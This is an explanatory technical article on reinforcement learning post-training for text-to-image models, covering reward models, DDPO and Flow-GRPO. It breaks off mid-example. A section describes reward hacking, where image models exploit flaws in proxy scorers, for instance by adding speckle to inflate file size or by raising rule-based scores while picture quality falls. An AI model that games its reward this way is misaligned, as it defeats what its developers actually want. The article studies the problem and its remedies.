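# Reinforcement learning for text-to-image models and the problem of reward hacking

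## How text-to-image models work and what reinforcement learning adds

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of the company's products create 4 billion images a week. Developers train text-to-image models in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns from an enormous collection of captioned images. In post-training, which is usually much shorter, developers train the network further to produce pictures that people want. Reinforcement learning has become a standard tool for this second phase. The model generates images, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

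Many different pictures would satisfy the prompt "three red apples on a table". *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), the notes to a course at MIT, therefore treats generation as sampling. Each prompt defines a probability distribution over all possible images. For this prompt, pictures that look like three red apples on a table have high probability, and television static has almost none. Generating an image means drawing one at random from that distribution. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution, so the model is trained on images that are treated as samples from it.

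A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of about 3 million numbers. Large models commonly reduce the computation by working on a compressed version called the latent. An encoder network shrinks the image to, say, a 64 by 64 grid, the model works on that grid, and a decoder network turns the result back into pixels.

### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model starts with spoiling a good picture. The training program takes a captioned image and mixes in random noise. In the standard version, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, set out, the mixture at step t is

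xₜ = √aₜ · image + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

where aₜ runs from nearly 1 (a clean picture) down to nearly 0 (only noise). The network receives the mixture and the step number, along with the prompt, and has to guess the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the guess and the truth.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each denoising step, the sampler uses the network's guess to estimate a slightly cleaner image, moves to that estimate, and usually adds a little fresh noise. It repeats this dozens or even hundreds of times, settling the layout before the fine detail. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) relies on this order, since injecting new noise partway through changes the detail that has yet to form but keeps the coarse structure.

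Flow matching, which many recent models use, swaps the noise guess for a velocity. The mixture now lies on a straight line,

xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

and the network has to predict the direction from noise to image, which is simply image minus noise. Many clean images could lie behind the same blurred mixture, so the best guess under a squared-error loss is an average over all of them. To generate, the sampler starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the learned arrows. With 40 steps, each step adds one fortieth of the current velocity. No fresh noise enters on the way, so the path is deterministic and the starting noise alone settles which image comes out.

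Diffusion and flow models are more alike than these descriptions suggest. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show that both describe the same gradual change of one probability distribution into another, and a sampler can follow the same learned flow with or without adding fresh noise. Researchers often call both "diffusion models".

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is started with a number called the seed. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed should produce the same picture, while changing the seed changes the picture. Fixing the seed therefore makes it easier to see the effects of training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) shows rows of images made from one prompt and one seed at successive stages of training, so that readers can attribute the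 changes to training rather than to different starting noise.

Samples drawn this way often fit their prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training the program blanks out the prompt in some fraction of cases, so that one network learns a velocity for the prompt and a velocity for no prompt at all. The sampler then combines them:

v = v(blank) + w · (v(prompt) − v(blank))

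At w = 1, guidance leaves the model unchanged. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Holderrieth and Erives write that almost any AI-generated picture a reader sees was made with a w of 4 or more. They call the method a heuristic, because above 1 the samples may no longer come from the training distribution, and the main argument for using it is that the pictures come out better. McAllister and colleagues add that guidance reduces diversity. So practitioners were already giving up some faithfulness to the training data, and some variety, for pictures people prefer before they used any reward.

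### Drawing token by token

Autoregressive image models work the way most language models do. *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. A tokenizer turns an image into a grid of codes from a fixed visual vocabulary, and the program reads the grid off row by row as a sequence. The model predicts each code from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The probability of a whole image is then a plain product, which *Mirai* (2026) writes as

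p(image) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1)

Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights the company published in November 2026, generates images this way, although Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, notes that most widely used open-weight image models are diffusion models. Some systems handle text and images in one network. *ARM* (2026), for example, describes a transformer that predicts text and image tokens in the same sequence, which its developers then tune with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Methods from language models need little adaptation here because a visual token has an explicit probability, just as a word does, but adapting them to diffusion models takes more work.

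### What pretraining leaves undone

A perfectly pretrained model would produce images distributed like its training images, which is different from doing what a user asks. Samples miss their prompts partly because web-crawled captions are often wrong or vague, and partly because networks fit their data imperfectly (*Generative Models*, 2026). According to McAllister and colleagues, pretraining is meant to give the model as much knowledge of the world as possible, with relatively little concern for the quality of the images or captions.

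Better pretraining might not close the gap. Black and colleagues point out that changing the diffusion loss to track likelihood (the probability the model gives to real images) more strictly often made the pictures worse. Captions also rarely mention some of the properties people want in an image. For example, people rarely label a photograph with its file size, so a user can't reliably get a small file by asking for one in the prompt.

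Developers can also continue training on a small set of well-chosen images, and *Lens* (2026), a report on an image model of that name, says that early post-training was mostly of this kind. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can use any score that a program or a person can give to a finished image, and it learns from the model's own output, including its mistakes. Ma and colleagues claim that it also has an advantage over training on only the model's best samples, a method that helps only if good samples are already common enough. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In experiments by Black and colleagues, the pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike". They think training on this prompt alone would probably have produced no improvement, since every attempt would have scored as a failure. The model improved on the prompt because training on other animals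 and activities carried over.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose the base model, the pretrained model before reinforcement learning, draws the correct number of apples in one picture out of four. During training, the model generates four pictures for the prompt. A counting program then gives a reward of 1 to the finished picture with three apples and 0 to the others.

A sample's advantage is how much better or worse it did than its comparison group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language models, the advantage is the sample's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct picture has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the choices that led to the correct picture more probable and the other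 choices less probable. If all four pictures had scored 0, none would have done better than the others and the group would provide no training signal, which is the problem in the dolphin example.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next actions. For an autoregressive model, the action is the next token. For a diffusion model, Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as an action: the policy receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the last step receives a reward, which is the reward for the finished image. They divide the process into steps because the exact probability of a finished diffusion image is intractable, while a single noisy step follows a bell curve around the network's estimate, so its probability is easy to compute. A deterministic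 flow sampler has no such probabilities for training to raise or lower. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, call this the key challenge in applying GRPO to flow models. The standard solution is to add random noise to the steps during training.

So far nothing limits how far the policy may wander in search of reward. Many methods therefore keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the base model, and charge the policy for departing from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

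average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more probable the policy's own images are, on average and on a logarithmic scale, under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Lai and colleagues give the policy that would maximise this exactly. It takes the reference model's probability for each image, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one. In the apple example the odds of a correct picture start at 1 to 3:

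| β | Odds of a correct picture multiply by | Share of correct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% |

A small β allows a larger gain in reward, but Lai and colleagues warn that it also lowers diversity and makes training less stable and easier to exploit. A large β keeps the model safe and close to where it started, but the reward improves little. Under the formula, two pictures with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so an ideal learner that cared only about the count would leave the lighting and style of the correct pictures unchanged. Real training falls short of this. McAllister and colleagues argue that in current methods only a small fraction of each update helps increase the reward, while the rest is noise that moves the model in random directions.

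### A recipe from language models

A program can check whether an image contains the right number of apples, but nobody has a formula for a pleasing composition. For goals like the latter, image researchers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method already used for language models. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes three stages: collecting human feedback, building a reward model and optimising the policy.

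In the first stage people look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The second stage fits a network that gives each output a score r, on the assumption that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Two images with equal scores are equally likely to win, while a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training on each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with the largest changes when the network had ranked the pair in the wrong order. The third stage trains the policy to increase these scores, normally with a KL penalty.

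The method became well known with InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version with 1.3 billion parameters followed instructions better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the method takes a lot of computation and is unstable. Each update needs fresh samples from the current model, several large networks have to run at the same time, and the policy can exploit any flaw in the reward model.

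Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It reads an implicit reward off the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's, and trains directly on the human comparisons. Most of the image methods in use have a forerunner of this kind:

| Language-model method | Image method | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update | DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues | A denoising step takes the place of a token |
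| DPO | Diffusion-DPO | The probability of a whole image is too costly to compute, so training compares denoising steps |
| GRPO | Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | The deterministic sampler gains random noise |
| Feedback from an AI instead of people | The prompt-matching reward of Black and colleagues | A vision-language model describes the picture, and a program compares the description with the prompt |

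The first row slightly simplifies the history. PPO was a standard method for simulated robots before it was applied to language models, and Bachman and Precup had treated data generation as a series of decisions in 2015. Most of the recent work falls in the GRPO row. Liu and colleagues count over 200 papers related to Flow-GRPO since the middle of 2025.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Developers want post-training to produce more beautiful pictures, nicer composition, and more expressive light. McAllister and colleagues call this vague goal the true reward and note that nobody can write it as a loss function. Training therefore has to use a proxy reward, a score that only partly matches what people want.

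Reward hacking occurs when a model scores high on the proxy by exploiting its flaws while the real quality of its images falls. For example, if a developer used file size as a proxy for rich detail, the model could fill its images with fine speckle, which compresses badly and makes the files larger. Black and colleagues saw this kind of high-frequency noise when they trained a model to produce large files, though large files were their actual goal.

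Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better images. Researchers have plotted this point for language models. Black and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a model that has moved too far from its original distribution to be useful. Overoptimization and reward hacking often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A badly flawed reward can lead to hacking from the first update, and long training can degrade images even when the model isn't exploiting the scorer. McAllister and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO began to produce artifacts after extended training, which they attribute to the slow accumulation of randomness in the updates.

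Researchers use the term "reward hacking" loosely. McAllister and colleagues apply it to such drift too, because a reward for accurate lettering leaves every other quality of the picture free to change. Pretraining avoids this problem because every training image supervises the whole picture. It is still useful to distinguish drift from cases where the model exploits a flaw in the scorer, because the remedies differ. A better scorer helps with exploitation, while drift from accumulated noise calls for a tighter KL penalty, less noisy updates or an earlier stop.

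## Choosing what to reward

A reward function scores a finished picture, usually together with its prompt, as a single number. The score may come from a model that predicts human ratings, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, a hand-written rule, or a general-purpose vision-language model (VLM) that answers questions about the picture. Training can degrade any quality the reward doesn't measure, so what the reward omits matters as much as its accuracy.

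### Rating looks alone

The LAION aesthetic predictor is about the simplest learned reward in use. It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The predictor uses only the picture's embedding, multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. According to Black and colleagues, the weights come from 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Scoring a picture takes one pass through the image network and a weighted sum.

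The score does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive painting of a cat scores the same for "three red apples on a table" as for "a cat". The highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so the score could also favour a painterly look even when the user asked for a plain photograph.

### Learning from human choices

A preference model learns from people's choices between images generated for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section converts the model's scores for two images into the probability that a person prefers the first. If the first image scores 1.2 and the second 0.2, that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.2 − 0.2))) = 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the image the person chose, so it is 0.31 if they chose the first image and 1.31 if they chose the second. The less likely choice also produces a gradient on each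 score that is almost three times as large (0.73 against 0.27).

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first general-purpose preference model for text-to-image generation. They took prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. Professional annotators rated every image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the set. A ranking of nine images yields 36 pairs, so two months of work on 8,878 prompts produced 136,892 comparisons. The model combines text and image features from BLIP, its underlying network, to compute a score. It overfitted quickly during training, so the researchers had to freeze part of the network.

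For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who were making pictures for themselves. Their web app showed two images for the user's own prompt, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the rejected one. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 such examples. PickScore is a version of CLIP whose score is the inner product of the text and image embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

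PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for both the aesthetic predictor and random guessing (which scores above 50% because ties earn half a point). This is weak evidence for Kirstain and colleagues' claim that PickScore is superhuman, because the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had in mind, and with 500 test examples the sampling error alone is around two points. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes scored the more attractive image above the more faithful one.

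The HPS series has moved to larger datasets and networks. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons and replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM with seven billion parameters. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for pairs from the image service Midjourney that came with users' own choices. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. The dataset also includes real photographs as examples of higher quality than older generators could produce.

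Most of HPSv3's improvement came from its larger network. Under the same training conditions, swapping CLIP for Qwen2-VL-7B raised accuracy on the new test set from 63.5% to 76.9%. HPSv3 also gives each score a spread to allow for doubtful labels, which added only 0.6 points. Training required 48 large GPUs, and the scorer takes much more computation to run. Ma and colleagues also shrank the training images to 448 by 448 pixels, about a fifth of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 picture, so a misshapen letter or a sixth finger in the background could easily vanish before scoring.

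Preference models also become outdated, because they learn from the image generators available at the time. *HPSv3++* (2026) tries to correct for this by accounting for the generator's capability and the stage of reinforcement learning. Training on more votes doesn't change what a preference score measures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, but notes that such a reward doesn't explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt.

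### Counting and spelling by rule

For some prompts a program can check the result. GenEval, a benchmark, uses an object detector to find the objects in an image and their colours, then works out where they stand relative to each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this pipeline into a reward. For counting, they used

reward = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

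If the prompt asks for four mugs and the picture has three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A picture with two or six mugs earns 0.5. Partial credit is useful in GRPO because a group of pictures that all have the wrong number can still provide a training signal. For prompts about colour or position, a picture earns part of the reward for the correct count and the rest only if the colour or position is also right.

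The reward for lettering works in much the same way. A program reads the text in the picture and counts the edits (letters to change, add or remove) that would turn it into the requested text:

reward = max(1 − edits / characters requested, 0)

If a sign should say "PHARMACY" and the picture says "PHARNACV", two of eight letters are wrong and the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Neither rule needs people to judge images. Liu and colleagues generated their counting prompts from templates and had GPT-4o write 20,000 prompts for signs, so the main work is running the detector or the text reader on every picture.

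These rewards are the closest counterpart to the checked answers that language-model developers use in mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. Someone who asks for a sum mostly wants the number, so clumsy working does little harm, but a picture has no final answer that can be separated from the rest of it. An image of four mugs can earn full marks even if the mugs blend into the table and the lighting is flat, because the rule covers only the count. Liu and colleagues tracked four other measures of image quality because their rewards could rise while quality or variety fell.

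The checker is also less reliable. Comparing two numbers is exact, but deciding whether a brown smudge is a fourth mug takes a neural network, which can be wrong, and GenEval's results have come to agree less with human judgement as generators have changed. No rule can check most of what people ask for, such as "a melancholy harbour at dusk".

### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM judge can, in principle, assess any request that someone can put into words. Black and colleagues used one indirectly, by asking LLaVA, an open VLM, "what is happening in this image?" They then used BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, to score how much of the prompt's meaning the answer contained. Details that the answer leaves out, such as the colour of a hat, have no effect on the reward.

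A more direct method is to ask a model a yes/no question. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VQAScore, in which the question is "Does this figure show {prompt}?" and the reward is the probability of the answer "Yes". This reward can capture small differences between pictures, such as 0.81 versus 0.84. The method needs no preference data, so it measures whether the picture matches the prompt and has little to do with taste.

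Other judges write out a rating. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained on human ratings and comparisons, rates single images in whole numbers. Su and colleagues suspect this makes its ratings too coarse. Coarse ratings lead to more ties, and if every image in a GRPO group gets the same rating, the group provides no training signal.

The remaining option is to show the judge two pictures and ask which is better. The answer can depend on which picture comes first, so *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that labelling the positions or asking the judge to reason first doesn't reliably remove this bias. Comparing every pair in a group of eight pictures also takes 28 judgements, or 56 if each pair runs in both orders, while scoring each picture separately takes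 eight.

### How often scorers agree with people

People often disagree about which of two images is better. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs and two researchers on 71.2%. A scorer that is 70% accurate on ordinary pairs may therefore be near the limit, though scorers can be more accurate on tests built from pairs with clear winners.

The table combines results from Ma and colleagues, *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, and Su and colleagues. The columns for ImageReward's test set, HPDv3 (the HPSv3 test set) and MMRB2 show percentage agreement with human preferences. For the last three columns, Su and colleagues paired each image with a right and a wrong caption, so its beauty could not affect the result. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

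| Scorer | ImageReward's test set | HPDv3 | MMRB2 | Composition (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 48.6 | – | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 66.0 | 59.8 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 59.5 |
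| VQAScore | 56.8 | – | – | 72.9 | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6 | – | – | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

HPSv3 does far better on its own test set, HPDv3, than on the other two preference sets in the table. Its accuracy falls from 76.9% on HPDv3 to 60.2% on MMRB2, a set of 1,000 pairwise comparisons, according to *RubricRM* (2026), that is new to all of these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large commercial VLM that simply compares the two images, gets 76.6% on HPDv3 and 75.1% on MMRB2. The accuracy reported in a reward model's own paper is thus a poor guide to how well it will do on a new generator's images.

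The older models do worse on the caption tests, where they can hardly tell left from right. They also count poorly on these tests, but do better on CountBench, where CLIP scores 82.6% and PickScore 73.8%. When the wrong caption swaps attributes between objects, ImageReward scores 83.9% and PickScore 64.9%. This is consistent with *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which says that ImageReward's score gives more weight to how well the image matches the prompt because its annotators rated that match directly.

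Su and colleagues argue that preference training itself weakens a model's visual skill. On their visual tests, HPSv3 averages 76.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they take to be its starting point, averages 89.4%. Ma and colleagues, however, say that they trained HPSv3 from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of this gap may come from the difference between the two base models. Su and colleagues provide better evidence by training a small VLM on ImageReward's data. Its agreement with human preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its visual average fell from 85.4% to 78.4%.

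Their explanation is that the two images in an ordinary pair differ in looks and in correctness at once, so a model can learn to predict the winner from looks. One can split any reward into two parts:

reward(image, prompt) = looks(image) + match(image, prompt)

When a pair consists of one image with two captions, the term for the image's looks is the same for both and cancels out, leaving only the match between image and caption to learn. Su and colleagues added about 37,000 such pairs to the training data. The visual average recovered to 85.3%, and agreement on preferences didn't fall. The fix was incomplete, since one of the two tests of spatial relations got slightly worse.

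A different fault appears when pictures are better than their prompts. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a language model expand short prompts into richer ones, drew images from both versions, and scored them. CLIP, BLIP, PickScore and ImageReward tended to give the richer images lower scores. Ba and colleagues explain this with an approximation:

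similarity ≈ shared information / √(information in prompt × information in image)

Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt contains 4 units of information. A picture that shows all 4 and nothing else has a similarity of 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Adding 5 units of light, texture and background lowers the similarity to 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.67, although the picture still shows everything in the prompt. This would matter most for strong generators, which already follow short prompts well and can improve mainly in visual richness.

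The evidence for the proposed remedy is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. Ba and colleagues trained new scorers on sets of three images and assumed that the one from the refined prompt was best. Their combined scorer gets 100% on pairs that include such an image, but only 66.4% on pairs that people had judged, where PickScore gets 74.8%. In 75.4% of cases, PickScore also ranks the refined-prompt image above the one users preferred, so it marks down the better image in that comparison only about a quarter of the time.

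All these tests may overstate how well the scorers work as rewards. The two images in a test pair often come from different generators, one of them clearly better. In GRPO, the scorer has to rank images that a single policy generated for the same prompt, and these usually differ less.

### Whether reasoning first helps

Several recent judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. UnifiedReward-Think, for example, adds long written reasoning to UnifiedReward. It does better than the plain version in pairwise tests, scoring 66.0% against 59.8% on MMRB2 and 68.1% against 66.0% on HPDv3. Su and colleagues instead used it to rate single images, as best-of-N selection and most reinforcement learning require. Its agreement with preferences was 53.6%, below even CLIP, and its visual average was 69.6%, against 77.2% for plain UnifiedReward. It was also much slower. But its developers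 had trained it only to compare pairs, so the poor ratings are stronger evidence against using a judge outside its training than against reasoning.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge for single images. The judge writes yes/no criteria for each case, checks the image against each one, summarises the results, and then gives a score. They trained a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model first on about 48,000 annotated examples of image generation and editing, then on about 4,000 preference pairs.

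In the second stage, Bai and colleagues ran into a problem with the Bradley–Terry formula. Under it, a gap of 3 between two scores gives the higher-scoring image a 95% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 5 gives it over 99%. Training with this formula always favours a wider gap, even when the order is already right, so the judge's scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. This is a problem because the reward should distinguish good images from slightly better ones. They replaced the formula with a rule that stops favouring a wider gap once the better image leads by a set margin.

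The trained judge scores 67.9% on MMRB2, ahead of HPSv3 at 60.2% and GPT-4.1 at 65.8%, but behind Gemini 3 Pro at 74.4%. On GenAI-T2I, another preference test, it leads HPSv3 by only 0.4 points. Before training, the VLM scored 59.4% on MMRB2 under the same scoring method. The same table also lists it at 64.5%, apparently under a different method, which would reduce the gain from 8.5 points to 3.4.

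*RationalRewards* (2026) likewise reports that an eight-billion-parameter judge that reasons first beats open models that output only a score. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the judges also differ in base model, training data or both. The evidence favours reasoning judges trained for the form of verdict they will give, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from the written reasoning.

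### Matching the reward to the purpose

Rules are best suited to rewarding correct counts, positions and spelling. Anyone can inspect the formula, partial credit gives a smooth signal, and a failure is easy to trace to the detector or the text reader. They should be combined with other rewards because they don't measure anything else in the picture.

A preference model is the practical choice for rewarding general appeal. HPSv3 has the best record among those that score an image in a single pass, though its result on MMRB2 is a reason to check it against new human choices before training on it. PickScore suits a small budget. The aesthetic predictor makes sense mainly when the goal is a certain look, or as an extra measure that takes little compute.

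For long prompts with several objects and relations, the reward should be a VLM's yes/no probability or the score from a preference model trained partly on caption pairs. An untuned VLM judges composition and position far better than most preference models do, but it is barely better than chance at predicting taste.

Large pairwise judges agree with people most often, but they are slow, which makes them more practical for comparing finished models than for training. If a training run generates a million images, each extra second of scoring per image adds about 280 hours of computing. The same delay adds only minutes when developers compare two finished models on a few hundred prompts.

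## Training with policy gradients, step by step

A diffusion model draws a picture in dozens of small steps, but the scorer rates only the finished picture. Policy-gradient methods use that one score to make each step more or less probable. Most later work follows two of these methods, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) from Black and colleagues and Flow-GRPO from Liu and colleagues.

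### Drawing as a series of decisions

Once each denoising step counts as an action, the other parts of a decision process follow. Black and colleagues define them like this:

| Part | In image generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next, slightly less noisy image |
| Policy | The probability the model gives to each possible next image |
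| Transition | The chosen image becomes the current image of the next state |
| Reward | The score of the finished image after the last step, and 0 after every earlier step |

An image generated in 50 steps is an episode of 50 actions. The episode's total reward equals the image's score, so maximising the expected total reward also maximises the average score.

Treating the whole picture as one action would be simpler, but its probability is intractable because countless paths from noise can end in the same image, and all of them count:

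p(image | prompt) = ∫ p(starting noise) · p(step 1) · p(step 2) · … · p(last step), over every possible series of noisy images

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in the DDPO experiments, each latent has 16,384 numbers. With 50 steps, this is an integral over about 800,000 variables, which nobody can compute exactly.

For a single step, the sampler computes a mean μ from the network's guess and adds random noise of a known size σ. The log-probability of the next image is then that of a Gaussian, or bell curve:

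log p(next | current, prompt) = −‖next − μ‖² / 2σ² + constant

The network controls only μ, and the sampler adds random noise to μ to produce the next image. If the finished picture scores well, training moves μ towards where that noise pushed the image, and if it scores badly, training moves μ away from there. Over many pictures, pushes that had no effect on the score cancel out, while pushes that raised it accumulate.

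### DDPO

The basic version of DDPO estimates the direction of improvement as

gradient = average over pictures of [ sum over steps of ∇ log p(next | current, prompt) · reward ]

Black and colleagues replace the raw reward with an advantage. They track a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtract the mean from the reward and divide by the standard deviation. An easy prompt therefore doesn't dominate training just because all its pictures score well.

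The formula holds only for pictures that the current model has drawn, so after one update the whole batch is out of date. Drawing pictures is expensive, and a second version of DDPO takes several updates from each batch. It corrects for the model's change with an importance ratio:

ratio = p(next | current, prompt) under the updated model / the same probability under the model that drew the picture

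A step that has become 1.2 times as probable counts 1.2 times as much. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, so DDPO borrows clipping from PPO and maximises

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage. For a good picture, making a step more probable brings no further benefit once the ratio passes 1 + ε. For a bad picture, making it less probable brings no further benefit below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues drew 256 pictures per round, made four updates from them, and set ε to 0.0001. They found that they needed a far smaller range than is usual in reinforcement learning.

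The main comparison was with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which adds almost nothing to ordinary denoising training. RWR generates images with the model, scores them, and continues training on them, giving each image a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. A simpler variant keeps only the top tenth of images and weights them equally. The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the three tasks were to make JPEG files smaller, make them larger, and raise the LAION aesthetic score. The prompts for the file-size tasks named 398 animals, and those for the aesthetic task named 45 common ones.

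Black and colleagues plotted reward against the number of pictures sent to the scorer, because scoring is often the bottleneck. DDPO clearly outperformed RWR on all three tasks. The version of DDPO with importance ratios did slightly better than the basic one, probably because it made more updates per picture. The two forms of RWR performed about equally.

"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" attributes the difference between RWR and DDPO to what each method optimises. RWR is theoretically justified when the training loss is the exact log-probability of an image, but it uses the denoising loss, which is only a bound on that quantity. DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step.

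RWR also used less fresh data than DDPO, since it drew 10,000 pictures per round. To separate the effect of data freshness from that of the method itself, Black and colleagues ran RWR with more and smaller rounds. This improved results up to a point and then made them worse, and RWR did not match DDPO at any setting. Liu and colleagues later found that RWR also failed to improve over time on a flow model, so the weakness isn't limited to one old model.

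In a smaller test with the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the average aesthetic score over 50 pictures from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 reward queries. Universal guidance, which uses the scorer's gradients to steer a model during generation without fine-tuning it, reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture instead of four seconds. DDPO's aesthetic gain also carried over to 38 animals that weren't in the training prompts and, less strongly, to everyday objects such as toasters. All these scores come from the reward that DDPO was maximising, so they show that it is a strong optimiser but not whether people would prefer the pictures.

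### Adding noise to a deterministic flow

DDPO depends on the random noise in each step. A flow sampler adds no noise, so training has no chance improvements to reinforce. The importance ratio is also hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues note that finding probabilities under deterministic dynamics means estimating how the flow spreads and squeezes nearby images, which takes a lot of computation.

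Flow-GRPO replaces the deterministic path, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with a random one, a stochastic differential equation (SDE). With t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), v for the predicted velocity and Δ for the length of a step, the update is

next = x + [ v − σ² / (2(1 − t)) · (x − t·v) ] · Δ + σ · √Δ · fresh noise

σ = a · √((1 − t) / t)

Liu and colleagues write the same equation with time reversed. The term x − t·v is the network's estimate of the noise still in the image. Each step therefore follows the velocity, removes a little extra noise, and adds fresh noise to replace it. The noise level a sets how much noise each step replaces, and Liu and colleagues use 0.7.

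Suppose the sampler is halfway, at t = 0.5, and takes a step of 0.1. The image contains noise of strength 0.5, and after the step it should contain 0.4. Following the velocity brings the strength to 0.4, and the extra removal lowers it to 0.351. The fresh noise has a strength of 0.7 · √0.1 = 0.221. The squares of independent noise strengths add, so the total is √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415, which is close to the target, and smaller steps bring it closer. Without the extra removal, the total would be 0.457, and the excess would build up from step to step.

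In the limit of small steps, the random sampler has the same marginals as the original flow, meaning that the noisy images at every t have the same distribution, though each path is now random. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) adds the condition that the velocity must be exact, but a trained network only approximates it.

In practice the approximation seems good enough: Liu and colleagues found 40-step pictures from the two samplers visually indistinguishable.

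### The group-relative objective

Each step is now a Gaussian, so the importance ratio and clipping work as in DDPO. GRPO computes the advantage differently, by comparing samples within a group. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how well a sample should score, so GRPO saves the memory that network would need.

Take a group of four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3:

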